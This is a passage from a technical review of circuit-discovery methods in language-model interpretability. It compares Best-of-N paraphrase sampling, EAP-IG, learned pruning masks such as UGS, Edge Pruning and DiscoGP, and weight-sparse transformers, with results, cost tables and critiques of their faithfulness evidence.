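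Further experiments tested whether the result held in larger models, using IOI on GPT-2 XL, and multiplication and astronomy questions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the Llama model, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the model, reached an average NDF of 0.4. EAP-IG did not reach that level with 300,000 edges.

A circuit with an NDF of 0.6 still behaves noticeably differently from the full model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where the model's logit difference is 3.80 and the baseline's is 0.03, such a circuit is about 1.5 logits off. If its logit difference is lower than the model's, it makes the right name about 10 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 45 times for the model. On multiple-choice questions, random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2, so scores should be compared with that range rather than with zero.

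Best-of-N is slower than EAP-IG by roughly the number of circuits it draws. The table gives the average time per MMLU astronomy question.

| Method | Setting | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 20 steps | 9.5 |
| EAP-IG | 500 steps | 120.2 |
| EAP-IG | 1,000 steps | 237.5 |
| Best-of-N | 1 paraphrase | 25.4 |
| Best-of-N | 4 paraphrases | 66.0 |
| Best-of-N | 9 paraphrases | 132.0 |

Best-of-N takes about 13 seconds per candidate. EAP-IG can run 500 steps on the original prompt in about the same time, but this does not give better circuits. It is therefore better to use extra compute for more candidates than for more precise scores. The returns diminish because later paraphrases mostly lead to the same circuits as earlier ones. The best score can never fall as paraphrases are added, because the earlier candidates stay in the set, so the rising curve is not evidence for the method.

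### Averaging the scores instead

Wu and Barez also tried averaging the ten score matrices and building one circuit from the result, as researchers do for capability circuits, but this did no better than using the original prompt alone. They attribute this to the averaging, which lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original prompt. An edge that scores 1.0 on the original and 0 on the nine paraphrases averages 0.1, which puts it below an edge that scores 0.2 on all ten.

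Ten prompts are also too few to remove much noise. If averaging a score over 100 prompts leaves an error of 10% of the mean, averaging over ten leaves 32%. Méloux and colleagues distinguish noise in the estimate from real differences in an edge's effect between prompts. A query circuit depends on those differences, and averaging removes them along with the noise.

Other researchers use repeated scoring to find edges on which the runs agree. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the graph for one prompt under many settings and scores each edge by the share of settings in which it survives. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a filter that scores edges on many resampled datasets and keeps the edges whose average score is reliably positive or negative. The filter's statistical weakness is that its confidence interval narrows with more resamples, even though they add no new data.

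Agreement and selection can give quite different circuits. If the model can reach an answer by two routes, and each ranking finds only one of them, a rule based on agreement may discard edges from both. Best-of-N keeps whichever complete route scores best, even if only one ranking found it.

### Other ways to draw candidates

Paraphrases are only one source of variety. Wu and Barez compared them with three others on IOI and MMLU astronomy, each time drawing ten circuits and keeping the best:

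- Gaussian perturbation adds random noise to the original prompt's scores before selecting the edges.
- Edge replacement swaps 10% or 30% of the original circuit's edges for random unused ones.
- Random selection ignores the scores and picks N edges at random.

Adding noise and replacing edges both found some small, faithful circuits for the astronomy questions, but paraphrases did better. The best of ten random circuits stayed at an NDF of about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Between 50,000 and about 200,000 edges, random selection did better than EAP-IG on the original prompt.

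Random selection fails at small sizes because the chance of including every necessary edge is tiny. Suppose an answer depends on ten particular edges out of 386,713. A random circuit with 5,000 edges contains each one with probability 0.0129, and all ten with probability 0.0129^10, or about 10^−19.

| Edges in the random circuit | Chance that one circuit contains all ten | Chance that at least one of ten circuits does |
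|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.3 × 10^−19 | 1.3 × 10^−18 |
| 50,000 | 1.3 × 10^−9 | 1.3 × 10^−8 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 1.3 × 10^−5 |
| 200,000 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |
| 300,000 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

A cluster that tested a million random 5,000-edge circuits per second would need about 240,000 years, on average, to find one that contained all ten. With 300,000-edge circuits, ten random draws would find one more than half the time, but a circuit with 78% of the model's edges explains little.

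The random circuits in the experiment improved earlier than this calculation predicts, since the calculated chance of including all ten edges is still negligible at 100,000. The model may have substitutes for some of the edges, or a circuit may recover part of the behaviour without having all of them. Either would make good circuits more common than in the toy calculation.

Edge replacement is almost as unlikely to add a particular missing edge. If a 5,000-edge circuit lacks one of the ten, replacing 500 of its edges at random adds the missing one about 0.13% of the time. The replacement must also keep the other nine, so the chance of success over nine attempts is about 0.5%. When edge replacement improves a circuit, the more likely reason is that it removed an edge that pushed the output in the wrong direction, or that the new combination of edges happened to produce an output close to the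 model's.

### Choosing and reporting on the same score

Best-of-N picks a circuit by its NDF and reports that same NDF. The score is exact and measured on a single prompt, so a lucky sample of prompts cannot inflate it.

A circuit can come close to the model's logit difference on one prompt for reasons unrelated to how the model produces it, and choosing the best of ten circuits makes such a match more likely. For example, if a meaningless circuit's normalized faithfulness were drawn uniformly between −1 and 3, its NDF would average 0.25, but the best of ten such circuits would average 0.82.

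Wu, Tonin and Cevher show that coincidental matches occur. They measure unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, where 0 is perfect. NDF equals 1 minus unfaithfulness, or zero if that is negative. For one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit with only 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 (an NDF of 0.73), but as they added edges, unfaithfulness rose to around 80. Adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the model, so the early match was probably luck. They compare such a match to two curves that cross at one point but are far apart elsewhere.

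They therefore suggest a "pessimistic" score, the worst result found at a circuit's own size or any larger size. Best-of-N does nearly the opposite by taking the best result at each size separately, so the winner at 5,000 edges may come from a different paraphrase than the winner at 10,000. One could apply the pessimistic rule to Best-of-N by checking that the winning ranking still works with larger edge budgets.

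They also found, in the method's favour, that very poor scores on single prompts usually come from a small denominator rather than a badly wrong circuit. The average NDF thus includes some undeserved zeros, as on the first marketing question, along with some undeserved successes.

The random circuits went through the same best-of-ten selection and scored about 0.2 at 5,000 edges, whereas the paraphrase circuits scored about 0.6 on MMLU, so selection alone does not produce the result. But random circuits are a weak control. In a random 5,000-edge circuit, nearly everything a node receives comes from the corrupted prompt, so all ten outputs probably stay close to the baseline and have little chance of matching the model by accident, whereas circuits built from real scores vary more.

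The noise and replacement variants are closer controls because they also choose among plausible circuits. They found some faithful circuits, which suggests that part of the gain comes from trying many variations of any sensible ranking. Paraphrases still beat them, so paraphrases seem to add information as well.

The most direct test would be to run the winning circuit on prompts that played no part in choosing it. For an IOI sentence, these could be the same sentence with other names, and for an exam question, they could be further rewordings. A query circuit does not have to work on every prompt, but one that fails on a slight rewording of the question is a poor explanation of the answer.

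A circuit found for one prompt can perform very badly on another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared the circuits for two subject–verb agreement prompts, which had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. On one of the prompts, the full model gave the expected verbs 0.12 more probability than the wrong verbs, and the prompt's own circuit gave them 0.07 more, but the other prompt's circuit gave the wrong verbs 0.22 more. This is a harsher test than a paraphrase, because the two sentences had different structures.

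Even on held-out prompts, a better score doesn't guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the worse of two equal-sized EAP-IG circuits had the better KL divergence in 24.4% of pairs.

### Complement circuits and shared edges

Wu and Barez offer several kinds of evidence that their circuits capture something real. In the complement test, for example, they removed a circuit's edges from the model and checked whether the remainder failed. It did, with NDF scores close to those of random circuits.

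This is weak support, because the complements failed for every search method Wu and Barez compared, including those whose circuits did not work. They acknowledge that a circuit and its complement can both score poorly when neither has all the necessary edges. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish good circuits from bad ones. Removing 5,000 random edges from the model would be a useful comparison, since it would show how easily the model breaks.

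They also checked whether the ten candidates are unrelated circuits that happen to give the right output or variants of one mechanism. For a randomly chosen IOI sentence, they compared seven circuits with a budget of 500 edges each: the capability circuit, the circuit from the sentence and the circuits from five paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original sentence, so a search that used only that sentence would have missed them. Other randomly chosen sentences also gave circuits that shared many edges.

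The 66 edges make up only 13% of each circuit's budget. Circuits from a sentence and its paraphrases had an average overlap of about 0.3, which means two circuits of equal size share a little under half their edges. The 66 shared edges are evidence against pure coincidence, because EAP-IG consistently ranks some edges highly. But all seven circuits contain them, so any difference in faithfulness must come from the remaining edges. Running the 66 edges by themselves would show how much of the behaviour they account for.

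### Steering with the chosen circuits

An experiment that judges the circuits by a measure other than NDF answers the objection better. Wu and Barez used prompts such as "The doctor said that", after which GPT-2 small tends to predict "he". Out of 986 prompts, they took the 50 on which the stereotypical pronoun was more probable than the other by over 0.5, and drew ten circuits for each. They kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

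For each of these prompts, they took the best and the worst of the ten circuits. They used sparse autoencoders to list the interpretable features active in each circuit, set the gender-related ones to zero and measured how much the bias fell. Zeroing the features from the best circuits reduced the gap between the two pronouns by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuits. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

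This shows that NDF carries information beyond the number it was built to match. It is weaker evidence that the best circuit is the right one, because the comparison is with the worst of ten. The effect was also modest in absolute terms. The best circuits' features reduced a bias of 0.54 in probability by 0.06, or about 12%.

A second version of the experiment used all 50 prompts, with one circuit each and no paraphrases. Wu and Barez split the prompts by whether the circuit's NDF was above 0.8. Features from the 27 high-scoring circuits reduced the bias by 0.91 logits, compared with 0.32 for the other 23. The high-scoring group started with a somewhat larger bias, 3.44 logits against 3.09, because faithful circuits are easier to find when the model is confident. The larger starting bias does not explain the gap, since the reductions are 27% and 10% of the initial bias.

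They also examined by hand a 100-edge circuit for "The doctor said that" with an NDF above 0.9. Early nodes had features related to doctors and medicine, and features related to men became prominent from the middle layers on. Some nodes had male features but no female ones, and none had only female features, which fits the model's preference for "he". However, the MLP in layer 9 had features related to women, and neither of the two nodes that feed it in the circuit had any. The circuit or the feature descriptions must therefore be missing something, despite the high score.

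### Is the computation really sparse?

If an exam question required half the model's edges, as EAP-IG suggested, there would be little point in looking for small query circuits. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for general text. They looked in 13 language models for the smallest subgraph that reproduced the model's whole probability distribution over the next token. Their method worked back from the output and kept every connected edge that carried a large enough vector. The error fell roughly in a straight line as the subgraph grew, with no sudden drop at any size, and they concluded that language models generally compute densely.

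By May 2026, the same group had changed its method and its conclusion. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured each edge relative to the others entering the same node, then repeatedly added the best available edge up to a fixed budget. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Further edges each helped only a little, and matching the full distribution still took a large subgraph.

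Both studies used the same error measure and the same way of switching off edges, so the main difference was the search. A search can only show that a subgraph of a certain size is enough. If it returns a large one, the computation may be dense or the search may be poor. EAP-IG's 200,000 edges turned out to reflect its ranking, not the model. A better method might also need fewer than the 5,000 edges that Best-of-N found.

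The circuit sizes are hard to compare because Kervadec and colleagues count edges separately for every token position. A 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore has about 5 million edges, and 0.1% of them is about 5,000. Their test is also harder than Wu and Barez's, because it compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of one difference between options. Kervadec and colleagues needed larger subgraphs when the model was less certain of the next token. Similarly, Wu and Barez found faithful circuits less often when the model was less confident.

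## Learned random masks: pruning by gradient descent

Best-of-N draws ten circuits independently, whereas learned masks use each draw to improve the next. Every edge gets a probability of staying in the circuit, and the model's weights stay fixed. At each training step, the search draws a random circuit from these probabilities, measures how far its output is from the full model's, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the error, while a penalty on circuit size pushes them down. After thousands of steps, most are near 0 or 1, and the edges with probabilities near 1 form the circuit.

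### Why a coin flip blocks the gradient

Consider one edge with probability θ, and hold the rest of the circuit fixed. Let L(1) be the loss (for example, the KL divergence from the full model) with the edge kept, L(0) the loss with it ablated, and λ the penalty per edge. The expected total is

f(θ) = θ·L(1) + (1 − θ)·L(0) + λθ

and its slope with respect to θ is L(1) − L(0) + λ. Gradient descent therefore raises θ when ablating the edge would increase the loss by more than λ, and lowers it otherwise.

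That slope is hard to compute from random draws. To draw the edge, the program picks a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the mask value k to 1 if u is below θ, and to 0 otherwise. A tiny change in θ almost always leaves k the same, so the slope of k with respect to θ is zero. Backpropagation computes gradients by multiplying slopes back through the network, so this zero makes the gradient for θ zero, however much the edge matters. Changing θ changes how often k is 1, which a single draw can't show.

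Measuring L(1) and L(0) for every edge would give the exact slope, but a single training step would take as much compute as a whole run of ACDC. An unbiased estimate that needs less compute multiplies the loss of each random circuit by 1/θ if the edge is in it and by −1/(1 − θ) if not. The same run can be used for all edges, but the estimate is very noisy. Suppose that ablating an edge changes the loss by 0.01, while the random choice of the other edges changes it with a standard deviation of 0.2. At θ = 0.5, even after subtracting the average loss, each run gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.4. It takes 1,600 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.01, the size of the effect. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried this estimator and found it poor because of this noise.

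Another option is to remove the random choice and let k take any value from 0 to 1, so that the receiving node gets a mixture of the clean and replacement values. The loss then has a useful gradient with respect to k. But Li and Janson point out that such a search tends to find a best strength for each edge, such as 0.4, which doesn't determine whether the edge is in the circuit. The methods below keep the randomness and use the mixture only to obtain gradients.

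### Hard-concrete gates and the Gumbel-sigmoid

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, devised the hard-concrete gate to remove weights from a network during training. Each gate has one learned number ℓ. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, a draw goes as follows:

1. Pick u uniformly between 0 and 1.
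2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + ℓ)/β). The temperature β controls how strongly s gathers near 0 and 1.
3. Stretch s to a slightly wider range, usually from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is k.

With β = 2/3 and ℓ = 0, a draw of u = 0.7 gives s = 0.78, which stretches to 0.84, so k = 0.84. A draw of u = 0.9 gives s = 0.96, which stretches to 1.06 and clips to 1. k is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in 17%, and in between in the other 66%. If training raises ℓ to 3, k is 1 in 80% of draws and 0 in only 1%.

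The gradient can pass through the sampling step because u, the random part, does not depend on ℓ. For a given u, k is a smooth function of ℓ wherever k is not clipped. The size penalty needs no sampling, because the probability that a gate is above zero has an exact formula, σ(ℓ + 1.6) at these settings. Summing these probabilities over all gates gives the expected number of edges, which gradient descent can minimise directly, as Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) note in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*.

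The Gumbel-sigmoid uses the same noise, since log u − log(1 − u) has the same distribution as the difference between two independent Gumbel random variables. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, compute s as above but skip the stretching, and set k to 1 if s exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The model therefore runs on a yes-or-no mask that includes the edge with probability σ(ℓ). The backward pass treats k as if it were s and uses the slope of s. This method, called the straight-through estimator, gives an incorrect but often useful gradient.

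### Uniform Gradient Sampling

Li and Janson looked for a relaxation whose gradient matches the true slope, L(1) − L(0), more closely. The average slope of L between k = 0 and k = 1 equals L(1) − L(0). So if k is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the slope of the loss at k is an unbiased estimate of L(1) − L(0) for that edge, whatever the shape of the curve.

This works exactly for one edge at a time, while the others are fully in or fully out. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) does it for many edges at once and accepts some interference between them. Each edge has a probability θ, and w(θ) = θ(1 − θ) sets how often the edge serves as a probe:

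- With probability w, k is uniform between 0 and 1.
- With probability θ − w/2, k is 1.
- With probability 1 − θ − w/2, k is 0.

Probes reduce the probabilities of the two certain outcomes, k = 0 and k = 1, by equal amounts, so the mean of k is still θ. Only the draws in which an edge was a probe contribute to its gradient.

The choice of w is a compromise, because using more probes for one edge makes its own estimate less noisy but disturbs the estimates for all the others. The program trains an unbounded number θ̃, where θ = σ(θ̃), so the chain rule multiplies the slope in θ by θ(1 − θ). An error in the slope therefore has little effect when θ is near 0 or 1, and such edges need few probes. Li and Janson minimised the expected squared error under simplifying assumptions and found that w should be proportional to θ(1 − θ) times the standard deviation of the edge's gradient. Including the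 standard deviation did not improve their results, so they left it out.

### One update for one edge

Li and Janson start every edge at θ̃ = 1, which makes θ = 0.731 and w = 0.197. An edge is then a probe in 20% of draws, fully kept in 63% and fully ablated in 17%. With their usual batch of 60 runs, each edge is a probe about 12 times per step. In each run, about 6,400 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are probes.

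Suppose the loss depends on an edge's mask value k as L(k) = 0.02(1 − k)², so ablating the edge (k = 0) raises the loss by 0.02. The slope is −0.04(1 − k), which is zero at k = 1, so attribution patching would score this edge zero. Now suppose we measure the slope at just three values, k = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The slopes are −0.032, −0.020 and −0.008, and their average is −0.020, which equals L(1) − L(0).

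With a penalty of λ = 0.005, the total slope in θ is −0.015. Multiplying by θ(1 − θ) gives a slope of −0.003 in θ̃. Li and Janson apply the update with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the first step is about as large as the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ̃ rises to 1.1 and the edge's probability rises from 73.1% to 75.0%. If ablating the edge had raised the loss by only 0.002, the total slope would have been +0.003, and the probability would have fallen to 71.1%.

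The penalty λ acts like ACDC's threshold, but the search keeps reassessing each edge as the rest of the circuit changes. This matters for edges that work in combination. In the earlier example of an OR node with inputs a and b, the gradient at the original prompt gives both edges a score of 0. Random circuits sometimes omit b, which makes a essential, so the average slope for a is 1 − θ_b, where θ_b is the probability of keeping b. The slope therefore rises as b becomes less likely. For an AND node the slope is θ_b, so it falls instead. The learned mask still gives a single circuit, and the size penalty favours keeping only one edge of an OR pair.

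### Optimal ablation

Every method above needs a replacement value for the edges it switches off. Li and Janson argue that most choices damage the model in two ways. The replacement deletes the component's information about the input, which is the effect the experiment should measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A value copied from another sentence may make later layers treat the prompt as that sentence, and zero may be a value they never received in training.

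Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, full model)

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower loss than the best constant, because the loss of a random replacement is the average of the losses of the constants it might take. Li and Janson find the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP, the loss with the optimal constant was 11% of the loss with zero ablation, 18% of that with resampling and 33% of that with mean ablation. They conclude that most of the damage measured in earlier studies came from spoofing.

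ACDC and EAP can't easily use optimal ablation in their search, because the best constants depend on which other edges are ablated and would need refitting for each candidate circuit. Learning a mask avoids this refitting because gradient descent already runs the model on thousands of partly ablated circuits, and each step can also update the constants. Li and Janson use one constant per node, so all ablated edges out of a head carry the same vector at every token position. They update the constant only through fully ablated edges (k = 0), because the gradient on a probe would favour the constant that works best when mixed with the true activation, which differs from the best constant for full ablation.

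### Results against ACDC and EAP

UGS found circuits with a lower loss than ACDC, EAP or a hard-concrete mask did at the same size, on both IOI and Greater-Than and with every type of ablation that Li and Janson tried. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, one UGS circuit had 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model. ACDC needed about 800 edges to match that divergence, and its best circuit of similar size to the UGS one had a divergence of about 0.42.

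Changing the ablation method made a similar difference. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. So a circuit's apparent size depends as much on the values substituted for the ablated edges as on the search.

Li and Janson also tested the manual circuits. On IOI with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one. With the other ablations, the learned circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower and used fewer edges. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the manual circuits came from careful study and should score well. This argument depends on the manual circuits being good, and the IOI circuit failed its own completeness test.

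Learned constants could themselves enable the remaining edges to do the task. To test this, Li and Janson fitted constants to random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges. The average loss was 2.72, against 0.18 for a UGS circuit. The constants did help the random circuits, which had a loss of 4.26 with counterfactual ablation, but not nearly enough to explain the UGS circuit's low loss. Random circuits are an easy control to beat here, as they were for Best-of-N.

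### Edge Pruning and a 13-billion-parameter model

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced a hard-concrete method at about the same time. Its masks interpolate between each edge's value on the original prompt and its value on the corrupted one. Because each node reads a different mixture, the program can't keep a single running total in the residual stream. It stores every earlier component's output separately and sums them again for each node, which takes a lot of memory.

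They found that edge masks alone did not reach high sparsity, so they added a mask for each node. An edge is active only if its own mask and the mask of the node it comes from are both on, so the search can drop all the edges out of a useless head at once.

Contrary to usual practice, they also scored circuits on prompts that were not used to find them. For IOI with 30 sentence templates, they trained on 200 prompts and tested on 36,084 others. Their circuit with 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as the ACDC circuit with 96.8%. The table gives the KL divergence and the running time on one Nvidia H100 GPU, at 96.6% sparsity, for three training set sizes.

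| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

Choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so neither ACDC nor EAP had a working circuit at this size. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the size of the dataset because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 3,000, with 32 prompts each. The methods performed much more similarly on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template. Edge Pruning also recovered the known circuits of two small transformers with compiled weights, but ACDC had already passed the same test with zero ablation.

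They then removed each circuit edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks.

The largest model tested was CodeLlama-13B, which Meta built for programming. It has 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues looked for one circuit on prompts that give an instruction and another on prompts that give three solved examples.

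| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Both circuits are more than 99.96% sparse. By chance, two circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge, so the 653 shared edges are strong evidence that the model handles both kinds of prompt with much of the same machinery. The instruction circuit was about as accurate as the model but gave the same answer on 90% of the prompts, so some of its errors were different from the model's.

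A circuit with a thousand edges is still hard to interpret, so Bhaskar and colleagues analyzed only one small piece by hand. A head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and a head in layer 10 attends from the next operand back to the operator and uses the first head's output. Together they may compute the value of a simple expression. The two heads behave the same way when the first operand is a long bracketed expression, which led the researchers to conjecture, but not test, that the model estimates that operand's value early and checks it later.

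### Masks on weights as well as edges

An edge circuit keeps whole heads and MLPs, with all their weights. Yu and colleagues use the Gumbel-sigmoid to train a mask on every weight together with one on every edge, in a method called DiscoGP. Its loss has three terms:

total loss = faithfulness + λc · completeness + λs · size

The faithfulness term is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the full model's answer. The completeness term is computed by reversing the mask and running everything outside the circuit, and it is low when the output is spread evenly over the possible answers. The size term is the average probability of keeping a weight plus the average probability of keeping an edge.

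The completeness term favors including backup routes, which a circuit can omit and still be faithful. The size term favors leaving them out, so whether the circuit includes them depends on the weights λc and λs, which the researcher chooses.

On IOI, the DiscoGP circuit kept 1.8% of GPT-2 small's weights and 2.0% of its edges. It chose the right name every time, while the rest of the model was right 49% of the time, about chance. The ACDC circuit, with 2.5% of the edges, was right only 52% of the time. On questions about facts, such as the capital of Canada, DiscoGP scored 98.5% and ACDC 0.1%.

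This comparison puts ACDC at a disadvantage because Yu and colleagues replace missing components with zero, while ACDC's usual search replaces them with values from a corrupted prompt. They defend zero ablation by arguing that corrupted values still carry most of the original information. On IOI, the clean and corrupted activations on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But a good counterfactual prompt should change very little, and the small remaining difference contains the information the experiment is testing. ACDC's low scores show that its circuits depend on the background activations that the corrupted prompt supplies, but not that its edges are the wrong ones for choosing between two names.

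Choosing which of millions of weights to keep is a form of training, so a weight mask might create a skill that the model never had. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tested this in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. They used DiscoGP to train masks on HuBERT, a pretrained speech encoder, and on a copy with random weights. On a task with 15 vowels, the masked random network reached 77.3%, far above chance. The masked pretrained network reached 89.2%, and the complete pretrained encoder with a trained classifier on top reached 79.8%.

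Wei and colleagues conclude from the gap between the first two figures that the circuits reflect what the model learned in pretraining. The gap supports this, but the 77.3% shows how much of a circuit's score can come from the mask alone. A circuit that beats the full model has probably gained some ability from the search. Masks on edges alone have far fewer possible settings, so they are less prone to this problem, but a mask trained on a randomly initialised model would be a useful control for them too.

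### Attribution first, pruning second

Most edges are irrelevant to any one task, and much of the time spent learning a mask goes to ruling them out. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first use attribution patching to select a promising subgraph, then apply edge pruning only to that subgraph. They report that this is 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness. On IOI, the hybrid method kept the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, whereas attribution patching alone discards them when the circuit has to be very small.

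Syed and colleagues had recommended the same order, with ACDC as the second stage. In both cases the second stage can only choose among the edges that the first one leaves, so the first stage has to keep enough edges to include those that attribution underrates, such as edges into an OR node.

### Tuning, rounding and cost

None of these methods lets the researcher specify a circuit size, such as 1,000 edges. With UGS, λ determines the size indirectly, so plotting size against faithfulness takes one training run per point. Li and Janson also raise the penalty by up to 50% for edges at nodes with few other edges, which concentrates the circuit in fewer components.

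Edge Pruning sets a target sparsity t and adds the penalty λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)² to the loss, where s is the current sparsity. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ grow during training while the circuit misses the target. Bhaskar and colleagues raise t gradually from 0 over the first 2,500 steps. Runs usually end slightly below the target, so the researchers sometimes set its final value to 1.1, which no circuit can reach, to keep the penalty pushing sparsity up.

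The initial gate probabilities also matter. Li and Janson got worse circuits when they started from random probabilities, because the result stayed too close to the random start. A common alternative is to start with nearly every gate open. *ConSA* (2026) does this with hard-concrete gates for a different purpose, choosing which attention heads can work with only a short window of recent text.

Training can also leave gates at values such as 0.4, which the researcher must round to 0 or 1 to get a circuit. With UGS this hardly matters, because nearly all probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, and Li and Janson keep the edges above 0.5. In their hard-concrete version, many parameters were still at intermediate values after 10,000 batches. Bhaskar and colleagues take the average of all mask values as the share of edges to keep, then search for the cut-off that gives this share, which usually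 fell between 0.2 and 0.8. The rounded circuit needs its own faithfulness test because training optimised the soft mask.

A typical Edge Pruning run on GPT-2 small takes about 45 minutes on one GPU. Each CodeLlama circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or 1,120 GPU-hours. That is about 1,500 times as much GPU time for a graph with 119 times as many edges, mainly because every step runs a much larger model. Memory is often a tighter limit than GPU time. Wei and colleagues calculate that DiscoGP's memory use for edges grows with the fourth power of model size, so even Llama-3.2-1B does not fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU. They reduced this to the third power by removing some connections from the search. Accuracy dropped only slightly on most tasks, but HuBERT's score on consonants fell from 79.4% to 71.3%.

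### Many correlated draws or a few separate candidates

UGS and Best-of-N both sample subgraphs but use the samples differently. With Li and Janson's settings of 10,000 batches of 60 runs, a UGS search draws 600,000 random circuits. Each resembles those just before it because the probabilities change slowly, and the search discards each one after computing its gradient. A backward pass on one random circuit gives information about thousands of edges. Best-of-N gets one score from each test and uses it only to choose among ten finished candidates.

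Gradients let a learned mask find combinations that no ranking contains, but the search needs many prompts or many steps. Rounding the mask may also produce a final circuit that the search never ran. Best-of-N tests the exact circuit it returns, and it took about two minutes for a single exam question in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

A learned mask is also more likely than Best-of-N to match a single prompt by coincidence, because it has hundreds of thousands of probabilities to adjust, while Best-of-N only picks one of ten circuits. All the mask methods described above learn from datasets, so they find capability circuits.

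Restarting a mask search several times and keeping the best result seems to offer only a small gain. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with 12 random seeds, and the KL divergences all lay between about 0.27 and 0.30, even though the circuits differed in many of their edges. Restarts help most when a search gives erratic results, as ranking from a single prompt does.

### Changing the model instead of the search

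Even a perfect search can find only circuits that the model contains. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the circuits themselves smaller. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

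They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, with every other node frozen at its average over the training data. The nodes are much smaller than attention heads and include single neurons and single channels within a head. Each edge is one non-zero weight. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

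Some of these circuits are small enough to understand in full. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. For a task on nested lists, the circuit computes the average number of open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model treat the list as if it were not nested. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence that a circuit is right than a faithfulness score on the prompts used to find it.

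Gao and colleagues' pruning method helps show how much random sampling contributes to a learned mask, because it draws nothing at random after the starting values. A step function turns each node's parameter into 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead of the step's. They also tried hard-concrete gates, but these did not beat the simpler version, which found much smaller circuits than an attribution ranking did. Gradients through the mask therefore seem to account for most of the gain over attribution, and the noise for less. But they did not try UGS, and they tuned their method heavily, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

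Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of leading systems. They suggest studying small sparse models for patterns that may recur in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two. Changing a "which quotation mark" channel in the sparse model changed the dense model's output in the expected direction. Pruning an existing network may not bring the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

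## A trained policy that removes edges

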